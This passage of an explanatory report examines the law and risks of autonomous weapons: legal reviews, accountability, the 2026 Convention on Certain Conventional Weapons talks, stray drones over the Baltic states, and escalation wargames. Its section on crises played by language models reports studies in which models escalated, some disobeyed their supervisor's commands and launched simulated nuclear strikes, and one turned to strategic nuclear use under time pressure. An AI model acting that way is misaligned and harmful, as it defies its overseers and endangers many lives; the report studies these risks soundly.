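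Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that sets out most of these rules, requires its members to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a member but reviews its weapons under its own rules.

A reviewer has to be able to predict what the weapon will do in normal use. The ICRC says that a weapon whose output its users cannot understand, predict or explain is illegal by nature, because using it would be like firing blind. The ICRC expects this to apply to many weapons that keep learning after activation. States must also repeat the review when a change affects how the weapon works, which would include a software update that alters how it selects targets.

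The treaty does not specify how confident a reviewer must be. Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted in 2015 that a test might show a weapon recognising lawful targets 30, 80 or 100% of the time, and that reviewers can only decide case by case what is acceptable. Neil Davison of the ICRC argued in 2018 that reviewers should be very confident, because the commander has to judge the attack earlier than with other weapons. Little is publicly known about what states require in practice.

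A review also covers only the uses a state normally expects. If lawyers approve a weapon for open desert and a commander sends it into a town, the attack may be illegal even though the lawyers reviewed the weapon properly.

### How guilt differs from state responsibility

A state can be responsible for an illegal attack even if nobody is guilty of a crime. Criminal law punishes people, while the law of state responsibility holds states responsible for breaking international rules.

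Most war crimes require intent. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can generally convict only people who meant to cause a result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. Its judges have interpreted this knowledge requirement to mean virtual certainty. For attacks on civilians, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted the lower standard of recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk.

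An honest mistake of fact removes intent. A pilot who sincerely believes that a bus is a troop carrier has not intentionally attacked civilians, even if the belief was careless. States usually must meet a stricter test. Most lawyers who have studied the question ask whether a reasonable commander with the same information could have made the same mistake.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can also be guilty of crimes that subordinates commit, if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine requires a crime by a person. A drone is not a subordinate in law and cannot commit a crime, so a drone's malfunction alone does not make a commander guilty under this doctrine.

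### Three versions of one attack

Suppose a drone sent to attack troop carriers destroys a bus and kills 12 civilians. The table gives the likely legal result if the cause was a malfunction nobody could have foreseen, a known fault that the commander ignored, or an enemy's tampering.

| | Unforeseeable malfunction | Known fault | Tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | No crime | Possibly a crime, if the operator knew of the fault | No crime, unless the operator ignored signs of it |
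| Commander | No crime | Possibly a war crime | No crime, unless the commander ignored signs of it |
| Developer | At most a civil claim | Possibly fraud, if the developer hid the fault | Possibly a civil claim over poor security |
| State using the drone | Disputed | Responsible, and owes compensation | Depends on how well it protected the drone |

**An unforeseeable malfunction.** The commander was mistaken about how the weapon would behave, not about the bus, which they never saw. Whether that mistake was reasonable therefore depends on the testing, the training and the choice of area. Armies may be too quick to call a malfunction unforeseeable. Long before the Patriot shot down the British Tornado, tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified aircraft. A commander who keeps using a weapon after a malfunction without finding the cause can no longer claim that the next malfunction was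 unforeseeable.

Victims would find it hard to sue the developer. In the United States, a 1988 Supreme Court ruling shields contractors that follow precise government specifications and warn of dangers they know about. The government is also immune from many claims over combat.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state is responsible when nobody was at fault. Rebecca Crootof and Yaël Ronen have proposed that states should pay for serious violations even then, but states have not accepted this. On the more common view, a reasonable mistake is not a violation. States sometimes pay for mistakes anyway. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because officials had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal opened no investigation, but the United States paid China $28 million for the damage and paid $4.5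 million to the injured and the families of the dead.

**A known fault.** Suppose trials show that one in five of the drones' attacks in towns hits the wrong vehicle, and the commander uses them in a town anyway. This is probably an indiscriminate attack, so the state is responsible. The commander's guilt is less clear. A one-in-five risk could count as recklessness, but it is far from virtual certainty. However, if the commander launches 20 such drones and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one hits the wrong vehicle is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. A prosecutor could then argue that the commander knew civilians would die, though no court has decided whether near-certainty across a group of attacks is enough.

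Courts have inferred intent from the choice of an inaccurate weapon before. In May 1995 the Croatian Serb leader Milan Martić ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb that killed at least seven people. At the range from which they were fired, the rockets could miss by about a kilometre, so they could not hit a specific target in a city. The Yugoslavia tribunal treated their use as evidence that Martić meant to attack civilians and convicted him in 2007.

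A general who learned that an officer was using the faulty drones in towns and did nothing could also be guilty, under command responsibility, because the officer is a human subordinate who may have committed a crime. An engineer who hid the test results to win a contract is less likely to be guilty of a war crime, since the ICC convicts people of assisting a crime only if they acted for the purpose of making it easier.

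An intruder who deletes a no-strike list so that a drone will attack a hospital may be guilty of a war crime, and the state the intruder works for may also be responsible. Sabotaging an enemy's weapons is usually lawful, but saboteurs must take care not to turn those weapons on civilians.

The state that launched the drone might plead *force majeure*, a defence for events beyond a state's control that make it impossible to obey the law. The defence fails if the state helped cause the situation or accepted the risk of it. A state that left a default password in place would have a weak case. Even a careful state might struggle, because intrusions are now a well-known danger, and the ICRC expects users to consider tampering and spoofing before they launch. The state would also have to prove the intrusion, probably by letting outsiders examine software it would rather keep secret.

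### When an accident breaks the peace

A malfunction outside a war raises the separate legal question of whether the state had any right to use force at all. Suppose a country deploys armed autonomous underwater vehicles that have passed its navy's usual tests. They stay at sea indefinitely and fire missiles if they detect an attack or an imminent one. Two foreign warships then cross the country's territorial sea under the right of innocent passage, which allows ships to sail through another state's coastal waters if they do not threaten it. The vehicles misclassify the crossing as the start of an attack and sink both ships.

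The victims get little help from the rules on distinction, because a warship is a military objective. If the country reasonably believed that its vehicles would attack only military objectives in self-defence, it may have broken none of the rules on how to fight. But the UN Charter forbids force between states except in self-defence, with the Security Council's authorisation or with the other state's consent, and here there was no attack to defend against.

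On a strict reading of the Charter, the country broke the law however careful it had been. Marko Milanovic, who has studied the question in the most detail, tentatively suggests a limited exception for honest and reasonable mistakes. It has some support in practice. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States suggested that a state might not be responsible for such a mistake, and several other governments, including Britain, France and Japan, seemed to agree. The United States later paid $61.8 million to the victims' families without admitting liability.

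The exception fits the underwater vehicles poorly. Milanovic has in mind reactions made with no time to deliberate. The vehicles did have to react that quickly, but the people who built and deployed them had months or years to think. To show that its mistake was reasonable, the country would have to defend the training data, the tests and the decision to let the vehicles fire unsupervised. A demanding standard would also require that it had hired people to try to hack the vehicles and had tested the vehicles against other autonomous systems, and a country that had done all this would probably have found the error.

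Governments have given this question little attention. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), found that position papers from the United States, Russia and China covered the use of autonomous weapons during a war but not the law on starting one.

### The dispute over an accountability gap

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that there may be nobody to hold accountable when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully. A machine cannot be punished, the commander usually lacks intent, command responsibility does not fit, and civil claims face the obstacles described above. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that if a jammed drone strikes behind enemy lines, nobody may be able to establish what it detected or attacked, and that a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while out of contact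 is unlikely to face prosecution. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only if people have meaningful control over the weapon.

The law professor Michael Schmitt replied to such arguments in 2013 that a person always decides to use the weapon and remains responsible for that decision. In 2019, governments agreed that responsibility for using weapons cannot pass to a machine, according to Kommersant's *Машинальный ответ*.

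Schmitt and the critics mean different things by responsibility. Schmitt is right that the law always gives someone a duty, since a person has to judge the attack and a state has to answer for its forces, but the critics are right that a breach of that duty may go unpunished. This gap between duty and punishment also exists for other weapons, as the embassy bombing shows, but autonomy probably widens it. Investigators of an ordinary strike can ask what the crew saw and why they fired. If the weapon was autonomous, they have to ask whether someone's trust in it was reasonable, and the criminal law on intent is poorly suited to that question.

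Several changes would narrow the gap in responsibility. Weapons could record the images and scores that led to each attack and, if they have a communications link, transmit them before impact. States could make it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon recklessly, or agree to compensate civilians without proof of fault. Compensation would help victims soonest because a court would not have to find anyone guilty first.

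### What the ICRC wants to ban

The ICRC accepts that existing law imposes strict limits, but argues that states disagree about what those limits are. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as any autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people directly. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and only where no civilians are present. The treaty would also limit how long, how widely and how often they could strike, and require effective supervision.

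These limits would prevent many unintended attacks, including those on buses whose use changes during the day. They would also rule out many of the uses that make the weapons attractive, such as searching for soldiers or supply trucks.

The proposed ban on autonomous weapons that attack people has a precedent. In 1997, after earlier restrictions had failed to protect civilians, most states banned landmines that a person sets off but left anti-vehicle mines legal. The ICRC regards mines as simple autonomous weapons. It also points out that bans have worked best when states adopted them before armies used the weapon, as with blinding lasers. States may already be running out of time to do this for autonomous weapons.

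### The expert text of September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that decides by consensus. On 4 September 2026 the treaty's group of experts adopted a text that could form the basis of new rules. The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, described it at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The text defines lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that the law of war applies to them, requires control and human judgement, and covers responsibility and measures to reduce risks.

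The definition is fairly broad. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded an understanding that it depends on a system's capabilities, whatever its designers intended. A weapon counts as autonomous if people give it a class of targets and it picks among them. A drone sent to find propane tanks, like the one that hit the apartment block in Zaporizhzhia, would probably qualify.

The text is weaker on reliability. The draft that went into the final session required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep those requirements. It also urged them to ban targeting people and to restore the earlier drafts' limit on targets to objects that are military by nature. HeadTopics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, which carries a report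 by the German technology site heise, says that the adopted text omits traceability, predictability and reliability. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced through last-minute deletions and fundamental changes. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень* reports that the United States and Russia had removed a requirement that a person verify AI-identified targets before a strike.

Some governments joined the consensus only because they believed it committed them to nothing new. Türkiye stated for the record that "must" in the text refers only to obligations each state already has, that states should carry out legal reviews according to their own duties, and that the text should not lead to a binding treaty.

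### The Geneva decision of 21 November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. The proposal had wide support. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had backed a call for negotiations, and more than 95 spoke in support of a treaty during the conference, according to a Stop Killer Robots count reported by the Turkish broadcaster A News.

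The United States wanted the experts to spend five more years on a non-binding instrument. Its working paper of 4 November, described in Vesti.bg's *САЩ ще блокират глобалната забрана на роботите убийци*, argues that existing law is enough, that states can update non-binding rules faster as technology changes, and that autonomous functions can reduce the risk to civilians. The last claim is plausible for some defensive weapons and for more accurate guidance, but it does not show that weapons choosing their own targets are safer. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the United States had also argued in 2025 that "human control" is a new term and not a requirement of the law of war.

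Russia took a similar position on the law, telling the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should decide how to keep human control. Its tactics were more obstructive. IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules* reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session, which no other state supported. Diplomats told The Guardian that Russia had deliberately dragged out the talks, while the US delegation looked for a compromise, according to RBC-Ukraine.

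Reports conflict on whether France and Germany supported a binding treaty. The Guardian listed both as opponents, while NPR listed them among at least 50 states calling for a strict timetable to negotiate one. Germany's foreign ministry told heise that it was ready to negotiate a binding protocol but could also support another mandate if everyone agreed on it, which may explain the confusion.

Early on 21 November the conference settled on a compromise. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument and then recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to A News. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told The Guardian that states can agree a treaty in 15 months.

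Any one of the 128 members can still block a binding result in 2028. Supporters could take the negotiations to the UN General Assembly, which does not need consensus, but a treaty made there would bind only the states that joined it, and the United States and Russia would probably stay out.

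## How a mistaken attack can widen a conflict and harm society

Without a binding treaty, the damage from a mistaken attack across a border depends largely on how governments react, and they usually have to react before anyone knows what went wrong. If a state retaliates for a malfunction, the result is accidental escalation, a wider or more violent conflict that grew out of an event nobody intended. In inadvertent escalation, a state acts deliberately but misjudges how the other side will interpret its action. Accidental escalation can lead to inadvertent escalation, since a state that retaliates for an accident may think its response is modest when the other side does not.

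### Why an accident is hard to recognise

Wreckage often shows within a day or two who sent a weapon, but rarely whether they aimed it at that spot, because a weapon that went astray can leave the same crater as one that worked as intended.

Even the country that fired a weapon may not know what happened. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, and early news reports blamed Russia. President Zelensky said he had no doubt that the missile was not Ukrainian. By the next day, Poland and NATO had concluded that it was probably a Ukrainian missile fired at incoming Russian ones. Earlier that year, India had accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile that came down about 124 km inside Pakistan. India took two days to admit the launch and blamed a technical malfunction, but its inquiry later blamed officers who had not followed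 procedure. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation and did not get one. Neither accident involved an autonomous weapon or led to retaliation.

Even a state that knows its strike was an accident may struggle to prove it, since a guilty state would also claim a malfunction. Suppose another government thinks there is an 80% chance that the strike was an accident, or odds of 4 to 1, before the state responsible says that it was. If all innocent states and 90% of guilty ones would say this, the statement raises the odds only to about 4.4 to 1, or 82%. Suppose the state also grounds all its weapons of that type, which 70% of innocent states but only 10% of guilty ones would do. That multiplies the odds by seven, to about 31 to 1, or 97%. Actions that require a sacrifice are therefore much more convincing than statements, but a state in the middle of a war may be unwilling to ground a weapon it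 needs.

The sender could open its software to inspection instead. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains why this would work less well than inspecting missiles. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could measure neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. AI systems have no comparable test that experts on all sides would accept. Handing over targeting software would also show a rival how to fool it.

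Both governments also have little time to decide. The BrahMos missile spent only a few minutes over Pakistan. If an autonomous weapon strikes first, the country it hits also has to consider that dozens more with the same fault or the same orders may be in the air. Waiting for an investigation is then dangerous if the attack was deliberate, but so is retaliating for an accident.

### The flash war argument

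In a "flash war", automated forces on two sides would respond to each other faster than people could stop them. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* raises this concern and a related one, that planners may rely on AI recommendations they cannot examine.

The name comes from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US shares lost about a trillion dollars in value within minutes. One firm's program was selling a large number of futures contracts at a pace tied to trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly back and forth. This raised the volume, so the first program sold even faster.

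Weapons could form a similar loop if both sides' systems returned fire automatically. Suppose side A's weapons launch x attacks for each one they suffer, and side B's launch y. Each full round of replies then multiplies the number of attacks by x × y. If both numbers are 2, one mistaken attack leads to 4 attacks after one round and 1,024 after five. If each side takes 30 seconds to reply, five rounds take five minutes.

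The chain dies out if a × b is less than 1, so one side can stop it alone. If A's weapons launch three attacks for each one they receive but B's launch one for every four, a × b is 0.75 and the chain dies out. A side that requires a person to approve every attack brings its own number close to zero for the first few minutes, though it may take heavier losses during that time.

The comparison with markets understates the danger, because no authority can pause both sides of a war or undo the deaths. In 2010 the futures exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds, after which prices began to recover, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

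In other ways the comparison with trading programs overstates the risk. Those programs all watch the same prices and can trade thousands of times a second. Drones take minutes to reach a target, carry little ammunition and need people to reload or replace them, and rival weapons have to be within range of each other. A loop could empty the launchers along a stretch of front, but people would probably have to decide to spread the fighting further. A sudden local battle that puts leaders under pressure to respond to the casualties is more plausible than a war that machines fight from start to finish.

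No flash war has happened. The closest incident to the start of one involved only US forces. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16, and the pilot, warned by the aircraft's equipment, fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt, and the exchange ended there.

### The stray drones of 2026

In 2026, Ukrainian drones repeatedly strayed into friendly countries, which gives good evidence of how governments handle such accidents. In March, Ukraine was attacking Russia's Baltic oil ports, up to 1,000 km from its territory. On the night of 23 March, one of its drones crossed Belarus and came down in south-eastern Lithuania. Two nights later, another exploded in Latvia's Krāslava region, and at 3:43 a.m. a third hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station, less than 50 km from the Russian port of Ust-Luga. Military Times reports that nobody was hurt and the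 plant's output was unaffected. The commander of Estonia's forces was fairly confident that the drone had carried explosives.

More drones crashed in Finland at the end of March, and Ukraine apologised after Finnish authorities confirmed that at least one was Ukrainian, according to the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026).

The political damage was greatest in Latvia. On 7 May two drones flew in from Russia and hit a fuel depot in Rēzekne, 40 km from the border. They damaged four empty storage tanks and hurt nobody. Höller (2026) describes what followed in *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation*. Officials first said they had not shot the drones down because they could not guarantee the safety of people below. The defence minister, Andris Sprūds, then reversed this position and said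 that such drones must be shot down. Prime Minister Evika Siliņa said that Sprūds had lost her trust and the public's, and he resigned on 10 May, the same day Ukraine confirmed that the drones were its own. Siliņa announced her resignation on 14 May, and her government fell. The drones set off the crisis, but the governing coalition was already deeply divided over security, as the Kyiv Independent notes.

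On 19 May a Romanian fighter on a NATO mission shot down a Ukrainian drone over Estonia with a single missile, about 15 minutes after the drone crossed the border. It was the first such shootdown there. Ukraine apologised again and blamed Russian electronic warfare, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026). Fakti.bg's *Over 12 days* (2026) reports that French fighters shot down a drone over Latvia in June.

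The incursions continued into the winter. On the night of 10 to 11 November, at least four drones strayed into the Baltic states, and authorities told people in several places, including Kaunas, a Lithuanian city of about 300,000, to take shelter. Sytas and Golubkova (2026), in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*, report no injuries there. Estonia's defence minister, Martin Herem, counted 39 Ukrainian drones in Estonian airspace on 12 days of the year, six of which came down in Estonia, according to ERR News' *Over 30 Ukrainian drones breached Estonia's airspace in 2026* (2026). He said thousands of drones had attacked targets in Russia near Estonia over the same period. Even if "thousands" means only 2,000, fewer than 2% of them entered Estonia.

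### Whether Russia redirected the drones

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said that Russia diverted the drones on purpose in the Rēzekne strike. Höller calls his statement the strongest public confirmation yet of the tactic. But Ukraine is at war with Russia and had just hit an ally's fuel depot, so it had good reason to blame Russia whatever the cause.

Russia jams and spoofs satellite navigation in the region, possibly only to protect its ports. In December, Herem listed human error, technical error and Russian air defences as possible causes. He said nobody could give a substantiated explanation for a drone that had crossed Lithuania and Latvia on 11 November before reaching Estonia. The University of Texas experiments also suggest that spoofing can push a drone off course much more easily than it can steer one to a chosen building. Russia may therefore have meant to drive drones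 away without caring where they went, which would be reckless but different from aiming them at Latvia.

There is no public evidence that these drones chose their own targets, so they were probably not autonomous weapons. The two that struck Rēzekne might have recognised the fuel tanks they hit, since Ukraine had sent its drones to attack targets in Russia that included oil facilities, but nobody has shown that they did. An autonomous weapon could be more dangerous after straying than a drone flying to fixed coordinates, which hits whatever is there. If it were trained to find fuel tanks, it could search for them in the wrong country.

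### Why no wider war followed

The Baltic governments blamed Russia's invasion for the incidents and continued to defend Ukraine's right to strike back. After the March crashes, none of the three signalled it would invoke Article 4 of NATO's treaty, which calls for consultations, or Article 5, which treats an attack on one member as an attack on all.

According to Military Times, Estonia's Lieutenant General Andrus Merilo said his forces would not engage drones if there was the slightest risk of the action carrying over into Russia. Herem said Russia also avoids firing towards Estonia. This restraint makes drones near the border very hard to shoot down, so some get through.

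Russia used the incidents to pressure its neighbours. It repeatedly accused the Baltic states of letting Ukraine use their airspace, which all three denied, according to dpa-AFX's *Estland* (2026). On 19 May, its foreign intelligence service claimed that Ukrainian drone troops were stationed at Latvian bases and said that the locations of Latvia's "decision-making centers" were well known. Former president Dmitry Medvedev suggested that the Baltic countries invoke Article 5 against Ukraine. As of early December, the reports describe no Russian attack in response. But the threats show that an accident can also widen a war if a third country treats it as proof of a plot and uses it as a pretext to attack.

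Staying calm was easier in these conditions because the victims trusted the sender, the sender apologised, and nobody had died by May. Höller attributes the lack of deaths mostly to luck. The reaction was sharper when the drones came from an adversary. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, where NATO aircraft shot several down. President Trump said the incursion could have been a mistake. Poland's prime minister insisted that it was not, and his government invoked Article 4. Even that dispute led to consultations and stronger air defences rather than fighting. Nobody can know how either case would have gone if a drone had hit a crowded school.

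### What wargames suggest

Real cases are few, so researchers also use wargames, in which people act out decisions in an invented crisis. RAND, an American research institute, ran one for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The game was set in a future East Asia where China, the United States and Japan all have large automated forces. RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, describes the game move by move.

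In the wargame, the United States and Japan held exercises near the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, and China only watched. China then followed its AI's advice and sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players saw no point in this and did not understand what it was meant to signal. When the blockade failed, China turned to submarines, sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship and shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting the submarines. The United States and Japan responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew with damage and casualties, and the game ended there. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

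No system malfunctioned in this account. China's side apparently thought that attacking unmanned ships and aircraft was a low-risk way to apply pressure, but its opponents disagreed. RAND concluded that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. The first arrangement has a drawback, since it left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves. A single game with one set of players can show that such a sequence is possible but not how likely it is.

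In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft. Four randomly chosen teams learned that the aircraft was a drone, and the other three learned that four people aboard had died. None of the drone teams recommended military strikes, but all three of the others did.

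There were only seven teams, but they split completely by aircraft type. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to recommend strikes anyway, the chance of this exact split would be 1 in 35, or about 3%. In a survey, 158 US officers also favoured, on average, a milder response to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued.

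In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria.

Lin-Greenberg studied what happens when a country loses a drone, so his result applies best when one side's autonomous defences shoot down the other side's drone by mistake. A mistaken attack by a drone, however, may kill people. The side attacked would then be in much the same position as the teams that lost a crew, all of which chose to strike. His result therefore does not show that autonomous weapons make accidents safer.

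This restraint may have limits. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated drone losses to bring stronger responses, and in the RAND game the loss of unmanned aircraft led to an attack on a crewed submarine. Leaders with drones may also enter confrontations they would otherwise avoid. According to Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg later argued that this makes clashes more frequent, though generally less intense. More frequent clashes would mean more chances for a faulty weapon to hit someone.

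A separate RAND study of deterrence gives reason for caution about blaming the technology. It found that individual technologies usually enable deterrence to fail rather than cause the failure, and that the risk is greatest when several technologies together aggravate older sources of conflict.

### Crises played by language models

Armed forces are starting to use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to analyse information and draft options. A model could therefore help advise a government on whether a strike was an accident and how to respond. Several experiments have tested how models behave in a crisis, though none tested a weapon.

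In a 2024 study by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, five models each played the leaders of invented countries. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks, although peaceful actions were more common overall. Fujimoto and Benz report that a 2025 study of 12 newer models had similar results. Some models disobeyed their supervisor's commands and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not remove the problem.

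*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closest to the problem of mistaken attacks because its simulation includes accidents. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) led rival nuclear powers through 21 games and 329 turns. In each turn, both sides chose an action without seeing the other's choice. Occasionally the game replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act. The game disclosed the accident only to that model and showed its opponent just the action.

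Across all the games, threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. Models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to withdraw or make a concession. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline but won 75% of those with one, and under time pressure it became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons. These results cover whole games, so they do not isolate the effect of the accidents. The time pressure is still relevant because a government that has just suffered an unexplained strike also has limited time to respond.

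*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) was a larger test that looked at single decisions. It gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. Varying the country and the wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, but only 1.9% of the time.

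Those rates are hard to interpret. Two of the five options on the list were nuclear, so random answers would have given a nuclear rate of 40%. Two thirds of the escalation prompts also contained sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike. Adding those sentences raised the nuclear rate for three of the eight models.

The inconsistency probably matters more for a real crisis. The model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation prompts, even though only the order of the options changed between runs. An official who asked such a model just once whether to retaliate might get a confident recommendation and never learn that the next run would have given a different one. Asking several times would reveal this with little effort.

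None of these figures can be applied to an autonomous weapon, because a drone's image classifier does not reason about national survival. A model answering a multiple-choice question also has no evidence that anything depends on its answer. Real leaders have advisers and intelligence, and they can call other leaders.

### Living under weapons that nobody can predict

No population has yet lived for long under autonomous weapons that search for people or vehicles, so evidence about their effects on daily life comes from similar weapons.

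Researchers at Stanford and New York University interviewed more than 130 people about US drone strikes in north-west Pakistan for *Living Under Drones* (2012). People described avoiding funerals and other gatherings, and some kept their children out of school, because they did not know what a drone crew might consider suspicious. A Pakistani legal charity helped find the interviewees, so they may not have been typical. A UN commission found in 2025 that Russian drones had killed nearly 150 civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson in less than a year and driven many others from their homes. Human operators flew the drones in both places, and the commission found that those in Kherson attacked civilians deliberately.

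Autonomous weapons might cause less fear if users limited them to short missions far from towns. Otherwise, civilians could face a new uncertainty, because they would not know the target profile. A farmer cannot tell whether the software will classify a tractor as a missile launcher, and cannot surrender or explain anything to the weapon.

Landmines are a closer comparison in this respect, since they also attack whoever sets them off. The Landmine Monitor, an annual report by campaigners against mines, recorded at least 5,757 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2023. Of those whose status was known, 84% were civilians. Mines also keep people off farmland long after a war. An unexploded drone might do the same, unless it had a working self-destruct timer.

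False alarms also disrupt daily life. On 19 May 2026, a drone alert in eastern Latvia stopped trains, closed shops and interrupted national exams for ninth-grade pupils, and local media reported panic. Four days earlier, Helsinki's airport had closed for three hours over suspected drones that nobody found. Latvia issued nine alerts in May, some for drones that the authorities could not confirm. Each alert was reasonable, but after repeated false alarms people may stop taking shelter.

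### The spread to armed groups

Small drones have spread quickly to armed groups. Islamic State was dropping grenades from commercial quadcopters around Mosul by early 2017. Mexican cartels carried out only five recorded drone attacks in 2020, but 107 the following year. The count then more than doubled to 233 in 2022, and the first six months of 2023 alone brought another 260. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites these figures, along with reports that cartel members joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. The attacks had multiplied before those reports appeared, so the training cannot explain the rise.

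Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread so far. No publicly documented attack by an armed group appears to have used software that chose its own target.

The hardware is cheap, and anyone can download image-recognition software. It is harder to collect suitable training images and make the software work reliably from a moving drone. But a group that does not care whom it kills does not need it to be reliable. The group would have little reason to run hundreds of test missions or respect a no-strike list, so its weapons could make far more mistaken attacks than a professional army's. It might also be unclear who sent the weapons, which would make it harder for a government to tell the group's accident from an attack by a hostile government.

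### Victims without answers, and lost trust

Survivors of a mistaken attack often want to know why it happened, which is harder to find out when there is no crew to question. If Russia had encrypted the software in its Zaporizhzhia drones, the families of the three people killed there might never have learned that software guided the attack.

Even a state that admits and explains its mistake may not provide redress. The Pentagon admitted its error in the 2021 Kabul drone strike within three weeks, but it punished nobody. In 2020, it paid out none of the $3 million that Congress had set aside that year for civilian victims of US operations. Both failures involved weapons under human control, and autonomy would give officials another reason to say that nobody was at fault.

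Mistaken attacks can also make armed forces lose the trust of the people they protect. Estonia's nationwide alert after the Auvere strike caused confusion because it did not specify which region was in danger. Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former Estonian president, told the Kyiv Independent that continued incursions would start to affect opinion of Ukraine, and Estonia's then defence minister, Hanno Pevkur, urged Kyiv to control its drones better to avoid jeopardising Estonians' support. Jonatan Vseviov, a senior foreign ministry official, thought most Estonians understood that Russia was to blame. Latvia's government did fall, but the evidence from Estonia consists of officials' impressions, not poll results.

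Lost trust can also weaken a country's defences. For example, keeping the Patriot batteries on standby after the Tornado shootdown in 2003 could have delayed their response to a real missile.
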